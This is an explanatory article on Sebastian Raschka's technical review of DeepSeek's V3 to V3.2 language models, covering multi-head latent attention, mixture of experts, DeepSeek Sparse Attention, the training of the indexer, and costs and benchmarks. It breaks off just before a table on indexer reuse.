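# Sebastian Raschka's technical tour of the DeepSeek models from V3 to V3.2

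## The article, the models it covers and how it was received

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, a long article from December 2025, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains how the company changed its main models between V3, released in December 2024, and V3.2, released in December 2025. The models are open-weight, which means that DeepSeek publishes their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with enough hardware can run the models. V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and is a 690-gigabyte download under the permissive MIT licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

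Raschka's main finding is that the models' architecture barely changed from V3 to V3.2, apart from one large addition, a form of attention that needs less computation. Most of the other changes he describes are in how DeepSeek trained the models.

### Raschka and his method

In *About the Ahead of AI Magazine*, Raschka says he has worked in artificial intelligence for more than a decade, including as a statistics professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and as a senior engineer at Lightning AI. He is best known for teaching. His book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* shows readers how to program a model themselves, and his newsletter, Ahead of AI, explains new research to people who work in the field.

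In July 2025, Raschka published *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which opened with DeepSeek V3, and he kept adding sections as other companies released models. When V3.2 came out on 1 December, he planned to add a section on it, but there was too much to cover, so he wrote a separate article on the DeepSeek models.

Newsletter readers know the article as the *Technical Tour*, but the *Blog and Notes* list on Raschka's personal site calls it *From DeepSeek V3 to V3.2: Architecture, Sparse Attention, and RL Updates* and dates it 2 December 2025, one day after V3.2's release. A third-party reading library holds an extract from Ahead of AI's *From DeepSeek V3 to V3.2* marked "Last updated: January 1st, 2026". There is no note of what changed, and the date may refer to the extract rather than the article. In the only correction on record, Raschka swapped two figures after a reader pointed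 out that they were in the wrong order.

Raschka says he has no affiliation with DeepSeek, has not spoken with its staff and relies on public information, which in practice means the company's technical reports and the code it releases with the models. For example, his figure for how many earlier tokens each token may attend to under sparse attention, 2,048, comes from the code. He reports no experiments of his own, and the benchmark scores in the article are DeepSeek's. The article is therefore a good guide to what DeepSeek says it built, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. Raschka later wrote his own version of DeepSeek's sparse attention from scratch, which he added to the code that accompanies his book in May 2026.

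Raschka guesses at what is missing from the reports, and he usually marks these guesses with "I suspect" or "as far as I know". Several of them are about why DeepSeek released what it did, and some can now be checked against later events.

### Attention, the KV cache and reasoning models

Raschka writes for readers who already know how a language model works. Most of what a newcomer needs can be explained with one piece of text:

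*A farmer packs 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many eggs are left?*

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. This sentence has 17 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in each layer.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on. For a token at position t, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token s up to that point, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d:

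score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d

It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to one. The output for token t is the weighted average of the values.

The model starts its answer from the position of the final question mark. If the question mark's scores for "12", "5" and "farmer" are 2, 1 and 0, and we leave out the other tokens, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The output is mostly the content of "12", with some of "5" and a little of "farmer". A real model does this many times in parallel, in heads that each have their own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. One head might link "breaks" to "5" while another links "boxes" to "12".

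The model writes its answer one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. After the egg question, the cache holds 18 entries in every layer, and each further token adds one more to each.

Longer texts therefore need more memory and more computation. The cache grows in proportion to length, so a text of 36 tokens fills twice as much as one of 18, but the number of comparisons grows faster. If each token is compared with itself and all earlier ones, 18 tokens need 1 + 2 + … + 18 = 171 comparisons and 36 tokens need 666, nearly four times as many. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, each head in each layer makes roughly 8 billion comparisons. Multi-head latent attention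 (MLA), which V3 kept from V2, makes each cache entry smaller. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), new in V3.2-Exp, reduces how many earlier tokens each token attends to.

Different kinds of model respond differently to the egg problem. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may well continue with a second problem about apples, because worksheets tend to continue that way. Further training, known as post-training, can turn it into a chat or "instruct" model that simply replies "31". A reasoning model writes out its working (3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31) before answering, which uses extra tokens but helps with hard problems. Since a program can check whether the final number is 31, a developer can reward right answers automatically. DeepSeek based its method for training the reasoning model R1 on this kind of automatic reward.

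Raschka describes V3 as a base model and R1 as a dedicated reasoning model built on top of it, which simplifies the case of V3. DeepSeek also trained V3 to chat and began using that version in its chat service on release day. It built R1 from the untuned version, V3-Base.

Later DeepSeek models are hybrids, in which the user can switch reasoning on or off. Raschka points out that the team behind Qwen3, another strong open-weight model, split its hybrid into two models because separate models were easier to develop and performed better at their own tasks. He explains DeepSeek's choice by saying that R1 was mainly a research project for testing reasoning methods, whereas V3.2 had to be the best all-round model. He also suspected that DeepSeek might still release a dedicated reasoning model, R2. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) listed no R2 as of mid-November 2026, and the V4 models released that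 April kept both modes.

### The releases from V3 to V3.2

The dates below are those of DeepSeek's change log, except for DeepSeekMath-V2, which is not in the log and whose date comes from Raschka.

| Model | Date | Built on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | New base model, with MLA from V2 | Starting point for the comparison |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | V3-Base | Training: reinforcement learning for reasoning |
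| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | V3, like R1 | Training: revised post-training |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | V3-Base, after more training on long texts | Training: one model with and without reasoning |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | V3.1 | Training: fixes and better agent skills |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Architecture: sparse attention |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 27 November 2025 | V3.2-Exp-Base | Training: checking of mathematical proofs |
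| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Same architecture as V3.2-Exp | Training: wider reinforcement learning |

The architecture changed once after V3, but training alone could still raise scores considerably. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported a rise from 70.0% for the original R1 to 87.5% for R1-0528, which had the same design. How the company achieved this is mostly unknown. The model card, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, mentions more computing power and unspecified "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training". Raschka regretted the lack of detail and thought the hosted model probably just reasoned for longer. This is consistent with DeepSeek's release note, which says that complex tasks may use more tokens than with the old R1.

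The step from V3 to V3.1 was bigger than the article suggests. Raschka correctly says that V3.1 has its own base model, which derives from V3 and shares its architecture, but he doesn't mention that DeepSeek also trained the V3 base much further on long documents. This training used 630 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle to 32,000 tokens, ten times what the original V3 received at that stage, and another 209 billion to reach 128,000. V3 and V3.2 therefore differ in how much long text they were trained on, as well as in attention and reinforcement learning.

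The comparison is cleaner for V3.2-Exp because DeepSeek deliberately kept its training settings in line with those of V3.1-Terminus, released a week earlier, so that any difference in the results would come from the new attention. The two models scored about the same, and the release caused little excitement. Raschka had argued in September that its real purpose was to give everyone who runs DeepSeek's models time to adapt their software, since sparse attention needs custom code. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. It called the model an "intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", meant to test efficiency on long texts. Still, the trial period proved useful in the way Raschka supposed, as the company reported on 17 November, two weeks before V3.2, that it had fixed an error in its demonstration code for the new mechanism.

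Unlike the other models Raschka covers, DeepSeekMath-V2 specializes in mathematical proofs. Towards AI's *DeepSeek's V3.2 "Speciale" Delivery Challenges the US Frontier* confirms that DeepSeek built it on the V3.2-Exp base. Raschka includes it because DeepSeek reused its data and its way of rewarding proofs in V3.2, released four days later. DeepSeek released V3.2 alongside V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data and allowed to write longer answers. DeepSeek offered Speciale through its paid service for two weeks, until 15 December, though the weights remained free to download.

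Raschka's discussion omits one release, V3-0324. DeepSeek replaced the chat version of V3 with this update on 24 March 2025, raising its AIME score from 39.6% to 59.4%. The omission does little harm to an article about architecture, but it makes the improvement between R1 and V3.1 look more sudden than it was. Raschka recalls that people on social media spent those months calling the team "dead" and a one-hit wonder, though he thought a year between major releases was quite reasonable.

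### Reception

Most of the comments on Ahead of AI offer only thanks or praise. One reader asked whether the lightning indexer, the small network that scores earlier tokens in sparse attention, effectively creates a learned attention mask for each token. Raschka agreed, but clarified that the indexer learns to score relevance and a separate selector makes the mask from those scores. His reply is a little clearer on this than the article. Another reader compared the three models that check one another's work in DeepSeekMath-V2 to "a group project where nobody trusts anyone". The same reader wrote that OpenAI "gives you a vibe and a waitlist", in contrast to DeepSeek's 40-page technical report.

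Two outside publications recommended the article within weeks. On 5 December, Ben Dickson's technology blog, TechTalks, published *What makes DeepSeek-V3.2 so efficient?* (2025), which ends by referring readers to Raschka's "excellent deep dive". The explainer is mostly accurate, but it wrongly describes the KV cache as growing quadratically with the length of the text. As the egg example shows, the cache grows linearly, while the number of comparisons grows quadratically.

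The ML Engineer (2025), a newsletter for people who run machine-learning systems, called the article "the best breakdown" of the V3.2 release and liked that it explained the new model by way of the earlier ones. The item led issue 364, which The ML Engineer's *Year Archive* places in December 2025. Its author also saw V3.2 as a sign that open-weight models were becoming serious replacements for closed ones in commercial use, and that releasing fast gives a company an edge. Raschka did not draw these conclusions; he had set market share aside and stuck to the engineering. Neither recommendation involved checking his claims against DeepSeek's reports, so they show that practitioners found the article useful but are little evidence of its accuracy.

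It is hard to say how many people read the article. On 12 July 2026, Raschka announced that the newsletter had 200,000 subscribers, and by mid-November Raschka's home page listed over 233,000, but both figures are from well after the article came out. Reaction counts are available only for later pieces. In autumn 2026, Raschka's archive showed 468 likes for a March guide to attention variants and 352 for a May article that extended the coverage to DeepSeek V4.

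Searches for the article by title found no Hacker News thread and no sustained criticism. The closest thing to a technical challenge is one unanswered comment from a reader who had looked at DeepSeek's code and doubted Raschka's aside that MLA compresses queries only during training.

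## DeepSeek V3: compressed attention and mixture of experts

Raschka singles out two parts of V3's design: multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the KV cache, and mixture of experts (MoE), which reduces the computation for each token. DeepSeek had already used both in V2. Raschka explains MLA in a few paragraphs but skips MoE, which he assumes his readers know, and refers them to his earlier architecture comparison.

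### How MLA works

Ordinary multi-head attention caches a key and a value for every head. V3 has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, so with keys and values of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would add 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token to the cache in every layer. The model computes all 32,768 from the token's current vector h, which has only 7,168 numbers, so there is a lot of redundancy to remove.

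DeepSeek (2024) sets out the method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For the token at position t, a learned matrix first compresses h to a "latent" vector c of 512 numbers:

cₜ = W hₜ

Each head i then has two matrices of its own, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, which recover its key and value from c:

keyₜ,ᵢ = Aᵢ cₜ  and  valueₜ,ᵢ = Bᵢ cₜ

DeepSeek trains these matrices along with the rest of the model, so training determines what the 512 numbers retain.

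Position needs separate treatment. Apart from hiding later tokens, the attention formula ignores word order, so it would struggle to tell "packs 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5" from "packs 5 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 3", although the answers are 31 and 57. Like many current models, V3 solves this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. V3 applies it only to a small extra key r of 64 numbers, which it computes directly from h and which all heads share:

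rₜ = RoPE(P hₜ)

A head's full key is its 128 content numbers followed by these 64. Queries have the same two parts, and the attention score is the dot product of the query and key divided by √192. The model caches only c and r, so it stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768.

### How much memory it saves

At two bytes per number, V3's cache takes (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 KB. Ordinary attention with the same heads would take 32,768 × 61 × 2 bytes, about 4 MB, which is 57 times as much. That comparison overstates MLA's practical advantage, because few large models still use ordinary attention. Most use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, compares V3 with two such models. The last column below extends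 its figures to a text of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | MLA | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | GQA | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GQA | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| V3 with ordinary attention (hypothetical) | Multi-head | 3,998 KB | 512 GB |

An Nvidia H100, a common GPU (the type of chip that runs these models), has 80 GB of memory. With ordinary attention, the cache for one long conversation would fill the memory of more than six H100s.

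V3's advantage over Qwen comes partly from having fewer layers, 61 against 80. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists 1,152 bytes per layer for V3 and 4,096 for Qwen, a ratio of 3.6, compared with 4.7 across all layers.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out that the cache still grows linearly with context length under MLA. MLA also doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens. Zhao and colleagues mentioned sparse attention as one possible remedy four months before DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp.

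### Generating text without the full keys and values

When DeepSeek V3 processes a prompt, it projects the compressed vectors back to their original size before using them, which requires an extra matrix multiplication. It normally avoids this step when generating an answer, though Raschka describes the step as part of inference (running the finished model) without making this distinction.

The shortcut relies on a rule of matrix algebra. Multiplying a query q by a restored key A c gives the same result as first applying A, transposed, to the query:

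q · (A c) = (Aᵀ q) · c

Suppose the cache holds the single number 3 for "eggs", and A turns it into the key (2 × 3, 5 × 3) = (6, 15). A query of (1, 2) then scores 1 × 6 + 2 × 15 = 36. The model can instead convert the query to 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 and multiply it by the cached 3, which also gives 36. It converts the query once and can then compare it directly with every cached vector. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes the same approach for values, in which the model averages the compressed vectors first and expands only the result.

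Without the shortcut, restoring all the keys and values of one cached token takes 512 × 32,768, or about 16.8 million, multiplications per layer. The model would have to restore them for every earlier token each time it wrote a new one, or else store them and lose the memory it had saved. With the shortcut, each cached token takes 128 × (576 + 512), or about 139,000, multiplications per layer, which is about 120 times fewer.

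The full-size method is better for a long prompt. The model restores each token's keys and values once and uses them for thousands of queries, and each comparison takes less computation because the vectors are shorter. According to DeepSeek's V3.2 report, V3.1-Terminus, which has V3's architecture, uses both methods. It trains and reads prompts in "MHA mode", with separate keys and values for each head, and generates text in "MQA mode", in which all heads share the compressed vector. Raschka describes only MHA mode, and the omission matters for the rest of his article because DeepSeek built V3.2's sparse attention on MQA mode.

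*Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) notes that the shortcut is also why V3 keeps position separate. If RoPE rotated the restored keys, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens would sit between q and A, so the model would have to convert the query again for every earlier token.

Which method is faster also depends on the hardware. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, calculate that the shared mode performs about 242 operations for every byte of cache it reads. This suits Nvidia's H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, because that GPU can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The H20-3e can perform only 31, so its computing speed limits the shared mode. Meng and Pan converted V3.1's base model so that groups of 16 heads share their expansion matrices, which makes it practical to cache the expanded keys and values across several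 GPUs. On eight H20-3e chips, the converted model generated text 22% to 35% faster. Its average score on eight tests hardly changed, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05.

### The dispute over queries

V3 also compresses queries, during both training and inference. It compresses h to 1,536 numbers and expands these into the queries for all 128 heads, and the trained model has no other way of computing a query. Raschka writes that this happens "only during training, not inference", which a reader rightly questioned in the Ahead of AI comments.

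vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, also compresses the query during inference. Its *deepseek v2* file is labeled "Inference-only" and includes the compression, and the notes in its *mla attention* file list it as the first step of both modes. Merging the two matrices into one after training would not be a simple way to avoid this step, because V3 normalizes the compressed query between them. The merged matrix would also be larger, with about 176 million parameters per layer, compared with 49 million for the pair.

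The mistake may come from DeepSeek's stated reason for compressing queries, which is to save memory during training. The model never caches queries, so compressing them doesn't shrink the KV cache. Raschka makes the same remark in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which still included it after an April 2026 update.

### Why DeepSeek chose MLA, and which models followed

The *Technical Tour* gives memory as the reason for MLA. Raschka makes a better case in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, from March 2026, where he cites experiments in DeepSeek's V2 report. GQA models performed worse than models with ordinary attention, while MLA models performed slightly better than those with ordinary attention. He calls this "a much stronger justification" than memory alone. GQA also saves memory, so MLA's advantage over it would be that it does so without making the model worse.

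DeepSeek's V2 study tested MLA and GQA separately against ordinary attention, so it gives only indirect support for Raschka's reading that MLA did better than GQA. Leaving position aside, MLA can represent anything that GQA can, because the compressed vector could hold the shared keys and values, and the expansion matrices could copy them out to each head. Meng and colleagues' *TransMLA* (2025) converts existing GQA models to MLA. None of this shows that MLA learns better in practice. In the V3 report, DeepSeek claims only that MLA performs comparably to ordinary attention.

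In later tests from *MLAfication* (2026), which describes a way of converting existing models to MLA, the converted models generated text 1.03 to 1.55 times as fast as the GQA originals across twelve settings. Switching the GQA models to an 8-bit format gave a similar speedup of 1.09 to 1.50 times.

By March 2026, Raschka could list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Ling 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Sarvam 105B as models that use MLA. Sarvam's developers used GQA for their 30-billion-parameter model and MLA for the larger one. This fits what colleagues had told Raschka, that GQA seems to work better, or is at least easier to get right, below about 100 billion parameters. However, MLA has not become the standard. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found that attention designs remained varied.

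### Mixture of experts

After attention, each layer passes every token separately through a feed-forward network, and these networks usually hold most of a model's parameters. In all but the first three layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced the single network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router in each of these layers selects 8 of the other 256 for each token.

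The router has a learned vector eᵢ for each expert. It takes the dot product of this with the token's vector u and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, which gives the expert's score sᵢ. It keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum to get the weights gᵢ. The layer's output is then:

u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ · expertᵢ(u)

In a smaller version that picks two of four experts, scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 would send the token to the first and third experts, with weights of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

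V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and all the experts together have roughly 656 billion. A token passes through nine experts in each layer, which add up to about 23 billion parameters across the model. Attention and the other parts that every token uses make up the rest of the 37 billion.

Raschka explains in the comparison that a large total number of parameters lets the model absorb more knowledge in training, while activating only a small share of them keeps it efficient to run. He suggests that the shared expert helps because the other experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

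MoE saves computation, but the whole model still has to be in memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. The smallest unit DeepSeek used to generate text with V3 had 320 GPUs, each holding a single expert per layer. But Zhao and colleagues cite software that runs the full model on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens per second.

The router can also come to favour a few experts, which leaves the others idle and poorly trained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects whether the router chooses it but not how much weight its output gets. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. In the small example, if the third expert were constantly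 overloaded and the second underused, the second would overtake the third after about 150 steps. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### What else made V3 efficient

Raschka's article covers architecture and leaves out much of the engineering that made V3 cheap to train. DeepSeek did most of the heavy matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range, so if a whole table of numbers shares one scale, a single very large value can push the small ones to zero. To avoid this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, and added up the products at higher precision. It kept sensitive parts, including attention and the router, in more precise formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within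 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

Moving tokens between experts on different machines would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It also developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that transfers tokens while the GPUs are computing.

V3 also has a small extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead. DeepSeek added this multi-token prediction mainly to improve training and found that it raised benchmark scores. Whoever runs the model can discard the module or speed up generation by using it to draft tokens that the main model checks.

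DeepSeek reported that the full training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This cost excludes earlier research and test runs.

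## DeepSeek V3.2-Exp: attending only to selected tokens

With MLA, the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) reduces this computation by letting each token attend to at most 2,048 tokens in each layer.

Raschka introduces DSA by comparing it with sliding-window attention, which the open-weight models Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 use. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the token at position 100,000 can't attend to anything before about position 98,000, even if the relevant information is in the opening paragraph. DSA sets a similar limit on the number of tokens, but the model can pick them from anywhere in the text. Raschka first calls the pattern "more random", then corrects himself because the model learns what to select. His description in *DeepSeek Sparse Attention From Scratch* (2026) is better: DSA replaces a fixed pattern with a learned one. In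 a text of up to 2,048 tokens, DSA selects everything, so it gives the same result as full attention.

### How DSA selects tokens

A small network, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t. DeepSeek's V3.2 report defines the score as:

Iₜ,ₛ = Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ · ReLU(qₜ,ⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's 64 heads. For each head j, the model computes a query q and a weight w from the current token, while the key k comes from the earlier token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and DeepSeek chose it because it is fast. A selector then keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and the main attention works as in V3 but only on those tokens.

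In the egg problem, suppose the indexer has only two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and the selector keeps two tokens. The final question mark might then score three of the earlier tokens like this:

| Earlier token | q · k in head 1 | q · k in head 2 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| farmer | −3 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

The selector drops "farmer", so the main attention now gives "12" a weight of about 73% and "5" about 27%. With full attention, the weights were 67% for "12", 24% for "5" and 9% for "farmer". The selector removes the tokens, and Raschka points out that ReLU itself removes hardly any, because a token's total across many heads is rarely exactly zero.

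Each of the 61 layers has its own indexer, but all 128 attention heads in a layer share one selection. This is why DeepSeek built DSA on MLA's MQA mode, in which the GPU can fetch a selected compressed vector once and use it for every head.

### The indexer has its own keys

Raschka notices that the formula has many queries per token but only one key. He explains that the keys are "already compressed and stored in the KV cache", so the indexer doesn't need to process them again. The heads do share a key, but it isn't one of MLA's keys. The indexer's key has its own symbol in DeepSeek's formula, and the code computes it separately, as 128 numbers made directly from each token's vector h and stored in 8-bit form in a second cache. Ericsson (2025) goes through this code line by line in *deepseek sparse attention*.

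Hugging Face, which hosts V3.2's weights, also documents that the indexer in its implementation keeps "its own small per-token key cache", and the vLLM team allocates a separate buffer for it. In vLLM's 8-bit format, MLA's entry for one token takes 656 bytes per layer. The indexer's key adds at least 128 bytes, so DSA makes the cache about a fifth larger. The model also has to keep the cache entries for tokens it doesn't select, because a later token may need them.

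The indexer does compute its queries from the same 1,536-number compressed query that MLA uses in the main attention, and Hugging Face's version of the model can't run without that compressed query. This is further evidence against Raschka's aside that the model compresses queries only during training.

### Training the indexer and then the model

For DSA, DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, the base version of V3.1-Terminus, which had only used full attention. An untrained indexer would select tokens more or less at random, so DeepSeek trained it alone before using it for selection.

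During this warm-up the model kept full attention, and DeepSeek froze all parameters outside the indexer. For each token, it added up the main attention's weights across all heads and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a target distribution p. The indexer learned to match p by minimizing:

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ))

Softmax is the step in the attention formula that turns scores into weights, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. In the egg example, the index scores become weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. If the target is 67%, 24% and 9%, training will raise the score of "farmer" and lower the other two. DeepSeek ran this training for 1,000 steps, each using 16 texts of 128K (131,072) tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in all.

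DeepSeek then switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps of 480 such texts, or 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned to predict text from the selected tokens alone. The indexer still learned only from the main attention's weights, now just over the selected tokens, with no signal from the text prediction. This second stage used more tokens than the 839 billion that DeepSeek had used to extend V3.1 to long texts.

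### Does the cost become linear?

Raschka concludes that DSA reduces the complexity of attention from quadratic to linear in the length of the text. DeepSeek claims this only for the main attention and says the indexer is still quadratic.

For a text of 131,072 tokens, full attention compares about 8.6 billion pairs of tokens in each layer. With DSA, the first 2,048 tokens attend to everything before them and each later token attends to 2,048 selected tokens, which comes to about 266 million pairs, or 32 times fewer. The indexer still has to score all 8.6 billion pairs to select them.

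The indexer reduces computation because it needs only about 8,200 multiplications per pair of tokens (64 heads of 128 numbers each), compared with about 139,000 for the main attention in MQA mode. It also uses 8-bit numbers, which makes it faster still. The table gives the multiplications per layer for reading the whole text. Its figures for full attention assume MHA mode, which needs fewer multiplications than MQA mode and is what V3.1-Terminus uses for prompts.

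| | Full attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main attention | 352 trillion | 37 trillion |
| Indexer | none | 70 trillion |
| Total | 352 trillion | 107 trillion |

DSA does less than a third of the work of full attention, and the indexer accounts for about two thirds of DSA's work. Doubling the text from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens quadruples the work of full attention and roughly triples that of DSA. Raschka's claim of linear growth therefore doesn't hold for the mechanism as a whole, and it becomes less accurate as texts get longer.

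DeepSeek estimated the actual costs from its own service on Nvidia H800 GPUs, using a rate of $2 per GPU hour. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the following approximate values, taken from DeepSeek's graph.

| Position in the text | V3.1-Terminus, per million tokens | V3.2-Exp, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
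| 128,000 | $2.30 | $0.30 |

The cost per token triples between the two positions, whereas it would stay the same if the total cost were linear. It is still far below the older model's. These figures are DeepSeek's estimates for one type of GPU, and they include the benefit of software the company optimized for DSA, so they don't isolate the mechanism's effect.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), by Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues at the AI company Writer, reports independent measurements. On eight Nvidia H200 GPUs handling a single request, V3.2 generated 89.1 tokens per second after a 10,000-token text and 85.5 after 128,000 tokens, a drop of 4%. The indexer's scan took about two thirds of the attention time at 128,000 tokens, but attention was a small part of the total time. Text length matters more in DeepSeek's figures, probably because a commercial service handles many requests at once and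 can share much of the non-attention work among them.

DeepSeek cut the price of its paid service to $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens when it released V3.2-Exp. The lower price is weak evidence of lower costs, because a company can also cut prices to win customers. The price is the same for short and long texts, so it can't show at which text lengths any savings occur.

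### Did the model get worse?

DeepSeek wanted to make the model cheaper without making it worse. Its model card compares V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus on 14 benchmarks. The new model scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one. Its largest drop in percentage points was on HMMT, a mathematics competition, where it fell from 86.1% to 83.6%. It scored lower on five of the eight tests of reasoning without tools and higher on five of the six tests that involved tools such as web search. The differences are small and the card gives no error margins, so this pattern may be chance. Most of the benchmarks also begin with a short question, so they are a weak test of a mechanism that matters most for long texts.

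DeepSeek's V3.2 report also includes results from outside the company. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two unnamed models' answers, the two versions had closely matched ratings on 10 November 2025. This suggests users noticed little difference in ordinary conversations, but again, few of those are very long.

The two long-text tests are more relevant. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, and also did better on Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about long stories. Independent groups ran both tests after the release, on material the models had not seen.

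In all of these comparisons, V3.2-Exp had about 944 billion more tokens of training on long texts than V3.1-Terminus, which could have hidden some harm from sparse attention. DeepSeek reports no full-attention model with the same extra training, which it would have needed to measure the effect of DSA alone. The results do show that a company can switch an existing model to DSA and get one that is about as good.

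### The rehearsal and the return to Nvidia

Raschka guessed that V3.2-Exp was a rehearsal for a larger release, and later events fit that guess, because developers did need time to prepare. vLLM could run V3.2-Exp on release day, but the vLLM team was still checking their results against DeepSeek's and fixing a bug in how vLLM split the experts across GPUs. The early release also gave outsiders time to run the long-text tests that DeepSeek cited in December. DeepSeek described the model as a step towards its next architecture, which was also accurate, because V4 builds on DSA. DeepSeek may have had both purposes in mind.

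Raschka's other guess, that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after reportedly trying to train on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, is weaker. He bases it on the H800 cost graph in the V3.2 report, which shows what it costs to run the finished model. The graph shows that DeepSeek ran V3.2 on Nvidia chips, but not which chips it used for training or whether it had ever switched away from Nvidia.

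DeepSeek was supporting both Nvidia and Chinese chips. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) announces support in SGLang, another popular program for running models, and includes commands for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepLearning.AI's article counts V3.2-Exp among the first large language models to launch with versions for Chinese chips, after the Chinese government told domestic AI companies not to use Nvidia's. By April 2026, DeepSeek was testing its own software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a new way of overlapping computation with the transfer of tokens between experts made V4 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on general workloads, and that the company had validated the method on both. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of that code with the report.

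### Cheaper indexers in other models

Several other Chinese developers adopted DSA in 2026. Z.ai used it in GLM-5, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it in GLM-5.4, from November. According to Raschka's notes, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 layers, and DSA replaces MLA in the other 24.

The indexer is the part whose compute still grows quadratically, so much of the later work tries to run it less often. IndexCache runs it in only some layers and reuses the results in the others. Z.ai built this into GLM-5.2 under the name IndexShare, with one indexer for every four layers, and vLLM offers it as an option for V3.2. Reuse works because neighbouring layers select similar tokens. Dilbaz and colleagues' measurements imply that neighbouring layers of V3.2 share only about 1,200 of their 2,048 selected tokens, although the team describes the selections as nearly the same.

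They also tested how much accuracy V3.2 loses with fewer indexers. Their own method keeps all the indexers, but each layer uses the previous layer's selection so it doesn't have to wait for its own. The table shows the change from the unmodified model on three sets of long-text tests.

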